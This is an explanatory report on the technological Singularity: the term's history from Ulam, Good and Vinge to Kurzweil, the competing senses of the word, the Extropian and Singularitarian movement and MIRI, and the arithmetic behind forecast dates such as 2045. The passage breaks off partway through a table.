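# The technological Singularity as a movement: its forecast dates, the year 2046, and the standards for saying it has happened

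## What does "the Singularity" mean?

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians and statisticians developed the main ideas in the 1950s and 1960s, a science-fiction writer named it in the early 1980s, and a movement has formed around it since the early 1990s. Forecasts of its date range from 2000 to the middle of this century, and in 2025 and 2026 several technology executives said it had already begun.

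The best-known users of the term "the Singularity" have meant at least four things by it: a chain of machines that each design a better one, a limit beyond which nobody can predict what happens, a merger of people with their technology, and a quantity that reaches infinity on a definite day. These overlap, but one can happen without the others, so nobody can check a forecast date without knowing which one it refers to.

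### Where the word came from

The technological use of "singularity" goes back to a memorial article that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend John von Neumann died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found both computing and game theory. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways familiar to us.

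Ulam's sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it is thin evidence. He gave the conversation no date and put no quotation marks around the phrase, so the wording may be his own. Ulam (1957) sent a draft to J. Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 and apologised for having written it in haste. The sentence does not mention machines that think. Von Neumann's 1955 essay, which Fortune put online in 2013 as *Can we survive technology*, traces the crisis of the time to geography, arguing that the industrial revolution had always had new territory to spread into and was now running out of room.

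The Singularity's thinking machines come from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one in the twentieth century. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces Good's mechanism back to a 1959 text, and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think.

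Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983, his short piece in the magazine *Omni* compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, a transition that nobody on this side could see into. His worry was partly professional. He complained that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

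Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He quoted Ulam and Good but disagreed with von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking still of normal progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman intellect there would be no Singularity, only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He allowed for several routes to that intellect: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might grow so intimate that their users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain.

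The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the Singularity as a period, rather than a point, when technological change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil also claimed von Neumann as a predecessor, rather loosely. He printed Ulam's sentence as a quotation from von Neumann and took from it the idea that human progress is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each equal interval of time. Ulam had written only "ever accelerating", which can also describe growth that is not exponential.

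### Four senses of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had once forecast a Singularity himself, lost patience with the confusion and sorted the talk into three schools (Yudkowsky 2007). The Accelerating Change school (Kurzweil) holds that technology speeds up because it helps produce more technology. The Event Horizon school (Vinge) holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than we can imagine. The Intelligence Explosion school (Good, and Yudkowsky himself) holds that minds able to improve minds will create a feedback loop. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim, and Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099.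 On the strong Event Horizon view, nobody can make such a forecast. On the strong Intelligence Explosion view, the forecast is wrong because progress will be faster than the old curve.

The three schools leave out Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, which he treated as the culmination of the whole process, and the strict mathematical meaning of "Singularity". Both matter for dates, so this report distinguishes four senses of the word.

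Start with Good's runaway. The philosopher David Chalmers took it as the core sense, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out as premises that an opponent would have to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

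1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of will to build such systems, or active prevention. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone can accept the whole argument and still reject every date the movement has proposed. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across systems, and he granted that people might question this.

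The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Good supports it by supposing that humans design a machine more intelligent than they are. That machine is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans could have designed, including itself. The next machine can do the same, and so on. The sequence rises endlessly, but not necessarily far. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of intelligence, the second five and the third two and a half, and the gains keep halving, the sequence never gets more than twenty points above where it started. Good says "unquestionably" without addressing this possibility.

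Yudkowsky's strong claim includes a condition missing from Good's argument. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each fission in a critical mass of uranium triggers more than one other. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about nine more before the chain dies out. If it is 1.1, the chain keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit. Whether the average in real AI research is above or below 1 is an empirical question that Good's reasoning can't settle.

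Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides Good's explosion by how much of the supply chain AI would have to take over. In a software explosion, better algorithms alone are enough. The second type also needs AI to improve chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, needs AI-driven chip production as well. A software improvement has to wait for somebody to train a new model, whereas an improvement in chip production may have to wait for a new factory, so even people who mean exactly what Good meant can expect very different speeds.

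Vinge's sense of the word is more about what people can predict than about the machine itself. In Yudkowsky's wording, the strong form of the argument is that you must play at Deep Blue's level to know where the chess computer will move, and so nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence will do. But a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict with some confidence that it will win, so the argument doesn't rule out every prediction about a superhuman intelligence. Vinge did not keep to the strong form either. He speculated at length about minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, and he separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a different kind of mind. He suggested that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would not add up to any human insight. He was also inconsistent about the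 essence of the Singularity, which is superhuman intellect in one passage and an "intellectual runaway", the same idea as Good's, in another.

Good expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind, but Kurzweil focused on what would happen to people and expected them to advance along with the machines. He predicted that after the Singularity there would be "no distinction" between human and machine, that people would live as long as they wanted to, and that by the end of this century the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs, and the Singularity begins with the fifth, in which technology and human intelligence merge.

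That leaves the mathematicians' sense. In the simplest case a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, and Chalmers gave a neat example under the name "speed explosion", crediting the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the argument in 1985 and Yudkowsky with a short version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three. The total time is

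2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After four years there have been infinitely many doublings, and speed has passed every finite value. A hyperbola can reach infinity at a set date like this, but a quantity that simply doubles every two years grows exponentially and stays finite on every date. Kurzweil's curves are exponentials. He wrote that, from a strictly mathematical perspective, the growth rates "will still be finite", however much they look like a rupture to people without enhancements. His Singularity is therefore not a singularity in this fourth sense. No physical process can reach infinity either. Chalmers granted that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but he thought the name tolerable because speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range in a short time.

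### One world, different verdicts

In one hypothetical scenario, AI systems take over designing AI systems. Each generation builds a better one, and within a few years the latest is as far beyond the best human scientists in intelligence as those scientists are beyond a mouse. People consult these systems by voice and on screens, and they get better medicine and cheaper goods. But their brains are unaltered, and everyone can still easily tell a person from a machine.

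This world has had a Singularity in Good's sense but not in Kurzweil's, because people and machines have not merged. Whether it has had one in Vinge's sense is uncertain and depends on how badly people's forecasts now fail. It has not had one in the mathematical sense, since every quantity is still finite. The reverse case is just as easy to imagine. Implants might raise human intelligence by small steps over a century until there was no line between person and device. That would bring about Kurzweil's merger, though far more slowly than he expected, without an intelligence explosion.

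### AGI, superintelligence and related terms

Forecasters often use "Singularity" interchangeably with several other terms. Most of those terms name a level of ability, while the Singularity in Good's sense is an event.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. It is close to what Chalmers called simply "AI", and it has no universally accepted test. AGI could exist for decades without a Singularity, for instance if each copy were very expensive to run, or if it improved AI only about as fast as good human engineers already do. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in surveys of AI researchers, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched a surgeon at ten times the surgeon's salary might therefore count towards AGI but not HLMI. Neither definition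 requires the machines to build their own successors or to keep improving.

Superintelligence, the term most easily confused with the Singularity, means AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. In his reply to commentators on *The Singularity*, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. If human researchers reached superintelligence gradually over three hundred years, that would not be a singularity by this definition.

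Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors with little or no human help, is the mechanism, and its speed is a separate matter. According to one answer in an Effective Altruism Forum thread on the differences between these terms, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but still predicts a slow takeoff, meaning a slow passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. According to the same answer, a sudden takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, since ordinary improvement of AI by humans might produce a big enough leap. Evidence that AI systems have begun to build their successors is therefore evidence that the mechanism exists, but whether it runs away is a further question, the one about the average of 1 discussed earlier.

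### The same year, a different event

These differences in meaning matter because forecasters attach dates to them. Chalmers listed four forecasts, each of something different: Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021 (a forecast he later disowned), and Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence took longer than that. If the best machine in 2030 equalled an average person at everything but surpassed the best people at nothing, Kurzweil's forecast would have come true and Vinge's would not.

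Kurzweil predicts a human-level machine by 2030 and the Singularity around 2045, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Progress at light speed* when the book came out. A newspaper headline about "Kurzweil's prediction" may refer to either date, though they are fifteen years apart. A survey of AI researchers adds a third kind of date, because its median year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a forecast about the cost and quality of work. Comparing that year with 2045 doesn't show whether the researchers are more or less optimistic than Kurzweil, because the two dates answer different questions.

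## Who belongs to the Singularity movement, and why do dates matter to it?

People who meant different things by the Singularity, and expected it in different decades, shared a few mailing lists and supported the same few organisations. Their movement grew out of the Extropians, a circle of technology enthusiasts who gathered around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Bell started in 1988. The title, coined as the opposite of entropy, stood for intelligence, energy, growth and other things its readers favoured. The Extropians were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to take human beings beyond their present limits. They hoped to stop ageing, copy minds onto computers, and freeze the dead until medicine could revive them (cryonics).

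More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the magazine started the network that led to an email list in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians' T-shirts, their greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and their handshake, in which two people linked hands and reached upwards. Some members took upbeat new names. Max O'Connor became Max More, and another member went by Mark Plus.

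### From believer to activist

Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991. In a glossary posted to an email list, Yudkowsky (2001) gave Plus's original meaning, "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", and his own newer meaning, "Singularity activist". According to Yudkowsky's recollection, quoted on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), he asked Plus for ownership of the word when he decided to build a Singularitarian movement, and Plus agreed.

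Someone who thinks a Singularity is likely, dreads it and does nothing about it is a Singularitarian in Plus's sense but not in Yudkowsky's. Kurzweil added a third definition in 2005, when he applied the word to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. His definition includes many readers of his book who never joined a group. Estimates of the movement's size are therefore worth little without a stated definition.

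In 1996, Yudkowsky was already trying to separate the idea of the Singularity from the Extropian subculture. In a message quoted by a correspondent who signed as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), he advised against using the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". When Yudkowsky (1999) launched a mailing list for Singularitarians, he complained that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now, and that those who did lacked the resources to do it. The new list's purpose was to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He offered membership to people with time, brains, influence or money, and expected to relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest, because money was scarcer than brains. The list's rules excluded ethics, philosophy and the question of whether a given future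 was desirable in principle, which members could discuss with the Extropians instead.

The movement's closest thing to a creed, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), followed within a year. It set out nine principles, four that define a Singularitarian and five that describe what most Singularitarians think. A Singularitarian must have some conception of the Singularity, work towards it, treat it as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event", and want it for everyone. The last condition excludes some people who are trying to cause a Singularity. Yudkowsky wrote that someone who wants to be the first to copy her mind onto a computer, because she believes the first will rule the rest, isn't a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself isn't a libertarian. He also graded commitment, giving 25% for helping when an opportunity turned up, 50%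 for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning and creating them.

Nonsuppression, one of the descriptive principles, is a refusal to ban or obstruct dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky compared navigating the future by suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He expected nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom, to lead to a short, planet-wide war, but he still opposed regulating it and proposed building AI first instead.

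### What became of the organisations

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. Its president, Vita-More (2006), announced the decision to members on 3 May in a letter that called the institute's mission "essentially completed" (Extropy Institute, *Support our future*, 2006). The claim makes some sense because the institute's stated goals were to develop a philosophy, encourage debate and build a culture of activists, none of which required anyone to live longer or become more intelligent.

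*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to steer the way to the Singularity. In July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists as co-founders. At first he wanted to hasten the Singularity, but within months he began to doubt that a very intelligent machine would also be benevolent. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he admits he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". From then on he focused on "Friendly AI", a machine that would be on humanity's side.

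The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, from 2006 to 2012. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, a teaching company that had opened in 2009 on a NASA site in Silicon Valley. As part of the sale, the institute promised to change its own name so that the public wouldn't confuse the two organizations (MIRI, 2013), and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). There were other reasons to drop the old name. In MIRI's *Greetings From The Executive Director*, the institute's executive director reported that researchers said they could feel awkward working under a name that sounded "partisan". A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* thought that the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" anyway.

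A month after the renaming, MIRI (2013) described a shift away from "movement-building", and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its turn from public outreach to mathematical research to the same year. MIRI has since returned to public argument, but now opposes building superintelligence. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to its development. Yudkowsky founded the institute to bring about the Singularity and now wants governments to prevent it, although his *Principles* had rejected such suppression. He has disowned the earlier position, calling everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

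Singularity University became more commercial. By 2024 it had shortened its name to Singularity and was advertising executive courses, including a three-day programme on business opportunities over the next five to fifteen years. That horizon is far shorter than Kurzweil's and suits a company's planning cycle.

The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011, was the most literal of the dated projects. Itskov published a timetable in which a person would control a robot body through a link to the brain by 2020, surgeons would move a human brain into such a body by 2025, an artificial brain would house a human personality by 2035, and people would have bodies like holograms by 2045. Laboratories have shown crude versions of the first step, in which paralysed patients move robotic arms with signals from implanted electrodes. Nobody has moved a human brain into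 a robot body, and the 2025 deadline for doing so has passed.

### What a date does for a movement

Itskov put the year 2045 in the name of his organisation, and in February 2011 *Time* magazine headlined its article on Kurzweil "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Undated promises of immortality are old, and nobody has to do anything in particular about them. When a promise has a date, readers can work out how old they would be that year and whether they might live long enough to benefit.

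The Extropians also had a forecast date. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, an adapted copy of the institute's answers to common questions, gives the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity as about 2035. Its main argument is about hardware. A brain has some 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing at up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits a second. A personal computer of 1998 handled about 2 × 10¹⁰. A hundred of them, which together cost as much as hiring one engineer, would still have been 50,000 times too slow to match a brain. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, closing that gap takes sixteen doublings, or 32 years. Counted from 1998, that gives 2030, not 2035. The FAQ doesn't explain the other five years or address whether anyone would know how to program such a machine.

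In Vinge's sense of the word, the Singularity is the horizon past which nobody can say anything useful about the future. The same answers include the remark that one would expect this horizon to recede as time passes, because "the horizon moves with us". This definition is no use to a movement that wants a date, since its members would never reach the horizon.

A date can also work as a deadline. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 told its members that 2045 was "our deadline for the Singularity" and that greater awareness would make it happen sooner. It asked them to send messages to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. The suggested text was "Nanobot revolution, AI aware, technological utopia: Singularity2045."

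The group's importance is easy to overstate. Hundreds of people joined, but joining took only one click. Forum users suspected that it was largely the work of one very enthusiastic person, and one of them was willing to bet that nobody actually sent the messages. The group is more interesting for its reasoning, because it wanted 2045 to be both a certain forecast and an urgent deadline, and those are hard to combine. Kurzweil derives the year from what he regards as a law of technological progress. If the law holds, a message at a quarter to nine makes no difference to the date. If the messages do make a difference, 2045 is a target that people might miss, and Kurzweil's curves don't guarantee it.

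Yudkowsky kept the two apart more successfully. He wrote in the *Principles* that the Singularity happens because people "go out and make it happen", and that anything fated to happen regardless is destiny. His deadline was the arrival of nanotechnology, and he wanted AI to come first. He also wrote that 150,000 people die every day, which is about 55 million a year. To someone who believes that a Singularity would end death, almost any use of time other than hastening it looks frivolous. This reasoning assumes that the Singularity goes well. If it might kill everyone, as Yudkowsky came to think, the same calculation gives a reason to delay it.

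Dates also matter to people who hope to live to see the Singularity. Yudkowsky noted that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he would like them to stay that way until "Apotheosis", his word for the best outcome. Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029, according to "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. From that point, each year that passes would give a diligent person back at least a full year of life expectancy. Kurzweil was 22 in 1970, so he would be about 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Few men reach 97, but a healthy man in his late seventies has a fair chance of reaching 81. For Kurzweil personally, then, 2029 is the date that matters, because he expects medicine to keep him alive until 2045 if he gets that far. His case can't show whether forecasters in general choose dates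 within their own lifetimes, which is a statistical question.

Some Extropians signed up for cryonics in case the Singularity came too late for them. The FAQ reproduces a table by the cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle that shows the outcomes of signing up or not, depending on whether cryonics works. A person ends up alive only if they sign up and cryonics works. The table doesn't include the probability that it works or its price. The man who adapted the FAQ added a note that the reasoning strongly resembled Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have everything to gain and nothing to lose by believing.

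### Is it a religion?

Critics had compared the movement to religion well before that note. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated a joke he credited to the novelist Ken MacLeod, that it was "the rapture for nerds". In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he compared Yudkowsky's beliefs to a prominent geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison at length in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses appeal to people who feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect a new one, where they will live in purified bodies. He found the same pattern in popular books about AI, with computers in place of God and uploaded minds in place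 of the resurrected.

Becker's account of Kurzweil's plans to raise the dead fits Geraci's pattern closely. Kurzweil's father died in 1970, and Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine these with DNA from around the grave and his own memories to produce a likeness he can talk to. If Kurzweil himself dies too early, he intends to leave instructions for machines to scan his frozen body. Vinge anticipated the comparison with religion. In an afterword to a 1986 novel, which Becker quotes, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with what he regarded as objective evidence of a Singularity.

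On other points the resemblance is weaker. According to an early version of the Alignment Forum's entry on Singularitarianism, many Singularitarians reject the label because they have no authoritarian dogma or definitive text, nobody has to hold mystical beliefs, and believers gain nothing in the long run that unbelievers don't. Yudkowsky's *Principles* support most of this. In them he claims no authority over other Singularitarians and says the principles are not articles of faith. He says a member who expects the Singularity to set off Armageddon may say so, preferably once, but one who wants to bring about Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist.

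The claim that believers gain nothing extra is the weakest. It is true of the Singularity that Yudkowsky wanted, which would reach everyone alike, but not of cryonics, where only customers have a chance of revival, or of Kurzweil's advice to be diligent until 2029. People who take these forecasts seriously expect to benefit from preparing.

How people respond to contrary evidence is a better test of whether their movement is religious than outward signs such as a handshake. The movement's two best-known figures responded differently. Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. It wasn't able to, and in 2024 he told an audience in Texas that some of them would live for five hundred years. Yudkowsky dropped his forecast, marked his old creed obsolete and reversed his aim. People defending a revelation don't usually do that, though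 critics may still find his present views apocalyptic.

Comparing the movement to a religion does not show whether a Singularity will happen. In a 2007 exchange on the blog *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*, a defender of the idea answered the comparison by saying that the substance still had to be analysed, which seems right. A nuclear war would look much like the end of the world in the Book of Revelation, yet nuclear warheads exist. The defender also called the substance "vastly, vastly more plausible" than religious claims, but that assertion needs its own evidence. The comparison is still useful as a reminder that a forecaster may badly want the conclusion, which is a reason to look hardest at the steps that depend on judgement, such as the choice of a year.

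Sympathy with transhumanism doesn't commit anyone to believing in the Singularity either. Gareth John (2016), writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, called Kurzweil a visionary but was "not at all convinced" that any single event would change history. He expected many small steps instead. Many people who study advanced AI would say something similar, and they wouldn't call themselves Singularitarians, because studying the subject doesn't make them advocates.

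### The words travel without the label

Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary, posted for a small group of enthusiasts, defined "seed AI" as a system designed for recursive self-improvement and "hard takeoff" as a Singularity that takes hours or weeks, not months or decades. Such terms reached the AI industry partly through the movement's events. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to the 2010 Singularity Summit hoping to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who then put money into their new company, DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a little over a year after hiring Kurzweil.

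By the middle of the 2020s the movement's terms were ordinary business language. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and several company heads began using the word "singularity" in 2025 and 2026. Governments preferred "AGI". In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China, but set no target year. Few of these executives and officials call themselves Singularitarians. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose author has the word on his business card, expresses the hope that others will become comfortable using it.

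## How did Vinge and Kurzweil arrive at their dates?

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 and Kurzweil's date of 2045 both rest on the observation that computers had been getting faster and cheaper at a steady rate for decades. Vinge used his judgement to estimate a window from that trend and showed no calculation. Kurzweil published his calculation, so anyone can change its numbers and see how the date changes.

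### Vinge's window

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. But the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. People can keep pushing back the deadline if they only ever say "thirty years", so Vinge added fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

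Vinge's window is for the creation of an intelligence greater than ours, by any of the four routes he listed, and doesn't cover how long the upheaval afterwards would last. Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the paper with notes from 2003, allows for anything from a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours to a soft one lasting decades, perhaps more than a century. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he added that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff had begun and ended. A superhuman mind created in 2029 would therefore make his forecast correct even if the transition then ran into the next century.

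Vinge said he relied largely on the trend in hardware. He also described an August 1992 workshop, run by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of a brain. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, which is very close to Vinge's window, although he didn't say he had based his dates on the estimate. If he did base them on it, he left little time for software, even though he expected the programming to involve "lots of false starts" and thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had gone well beyond the brain.

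The workshop participants also knew little about how much computing power would match the brain's. One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the brain, and another thought the gap might be ten orders. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in 15 years, in 2007, and the larger in 50, in 2042. Vinge thought the larger gap might rule out a Singularity altogether, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips and growth in computing power would level off in the early 2000s.

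By 2003 Vinge believed he had missed the best argument against his forecast, that people might build the hardware but never learn to organise it. He offered a half-serious law for such a world, in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only linear progress in software. He still called the window reasonable. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by it again and noted that computers were on track with the hardware side of Moravec's picture, though he had been more worried about software.

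### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's date depends on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. His essay of that name (Kurzweil, 2001) presents it as a feature of every evolutionary process, from the first cells to computer design. Each stage produces better tools for making the next, so the next comes sooner. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, which speeds it up further.

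In Kurzweil's account, each method of making computers follows an S-curve, with slow progress, then fast progress, then a plateau as it nears its limits. He claimed that a new method takes over at that point, so growth across the successive methods stays exponential. He counted five methods so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last, and he expected it to expire by 2019, when three-dimensional circuits would take over. His evidence that this fifth changeover would come on time is the previous four. They give some reason to expect a successor, but they don't establish when it would arrive or how fast it would be.

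Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 bought. That number doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year after that. Ordinary exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but his points curved upwards. He concluded that the rate of growth was itself growing exponentially, and called this double exponential growth.

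A small model explains why it might. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Next he let spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, and made W grow at a rate proportional to N × V. Now the growth rate rises along with N, and the result is a double exponential. (His algebra goes slightly wrong here. The formula he printed simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential. The curve he fitted to the data is the right kind.)

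Kurzweil's model assumes no diminishing returns, so a given amount of computing adds as much useful knowledge in 2040 as in 1940, however many of the easy ideas engineers have already used up. He called his assumptions conservative, on the grounds that separate inventions multiply one another's effects. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a Letters from Prometheus blog post for the twentieth anniversary of his 2005 book, starts from the opposite assumption, that first steps are usually the easiest. It argues that progress can keep accelerating only if capabilities accumulate faster than difficulties. Kurzweil's model can't settle this disagreement because constant returns are one of its assumptions.

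His fitted curve is short enough to try out:

log₁₀ (calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve gives 10^−5 calculations per second for 1900, or one every 28 hours. It gives about 2.5 billion per second (10^9.4) for 2000 and about 10^16 for 2023, and it passes 10^26 around 2049. It rises by about 14 powers of ten in the twentieth century and by almost 17 in the next 49 years, so most of the growth that matters for the forecast comes after the data end.

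### The calculation behind 2045

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil turned the curve into a date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, reconstructs the argument with page numbers. The main steps are these:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world spends about $10¹² (a trillion dollars) a year on computing by 2030, up from a little over $10¹¹ in 2005.
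3. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so a year's spending buys 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, so each year people now build as much computing power as humanity has in its heads.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. A year's spending buys 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the last step. He said the early 2030s would not qualify because the new hardware would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

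The figure for humanity is based on ten billion people at 10¹⁶ computations per second each. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil had estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ for one brain, using the Extropians' method but assuming 200 calculations per second in each connection instead of 1,000. Ten billion people is also a high estimate, since about six and a half billion were alive in 2005.

The essay predicts that $1,000 will buy one "human race" of computing in 2049, four years after Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity. In another essay from about the same time, reprinted in *celebrating* (2020), a web collection for his book's fifteenth anniversary, he expected the Singularity "right before the middle of the 21st century". Halving the estimate for the brain makes the 2049 date less than a year earlier, so the rest of the shift to 2045 must come from a steeper curve or from rounding.

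### How fast would computing have to get cheaper?

The computing that $1,000 buys rises a billionfold between the first step and the last. If "early 2030s" means 2032 and "mid-2040s" means 2045, it doubles thirty times in thirteen years, or about once every five months.

A doubling time of five months is probably unfair to Kurzweil. AI Impacts reports his yearly output for the early 2030s as a range, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹, and at the upper end $1,000 would have to buy 10²⁰. From there, the price-performance of computing (the amount a fixed sum buys) has to rise by only six powers of ten, doubling about every eight months. His 2001 curve gives a doubling time of nine months over the same thirteen years. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he predicted still slower growth, with computers becoming a billion times more powerful in 25 years.

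Kurzweil's measured doubling time is longer than any of these. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he put it at "about every sixteen months" and wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. The two figures agree, since an 11,200-fold increase is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, which over eighteen years is one about every sixteen months.

| Basis | Growth in price-performance or power | Doubling time |
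|---|---|---|
| 2045 calculation, low starting point (AI Impacts) | 10⁹ in 13 years | 5 months |
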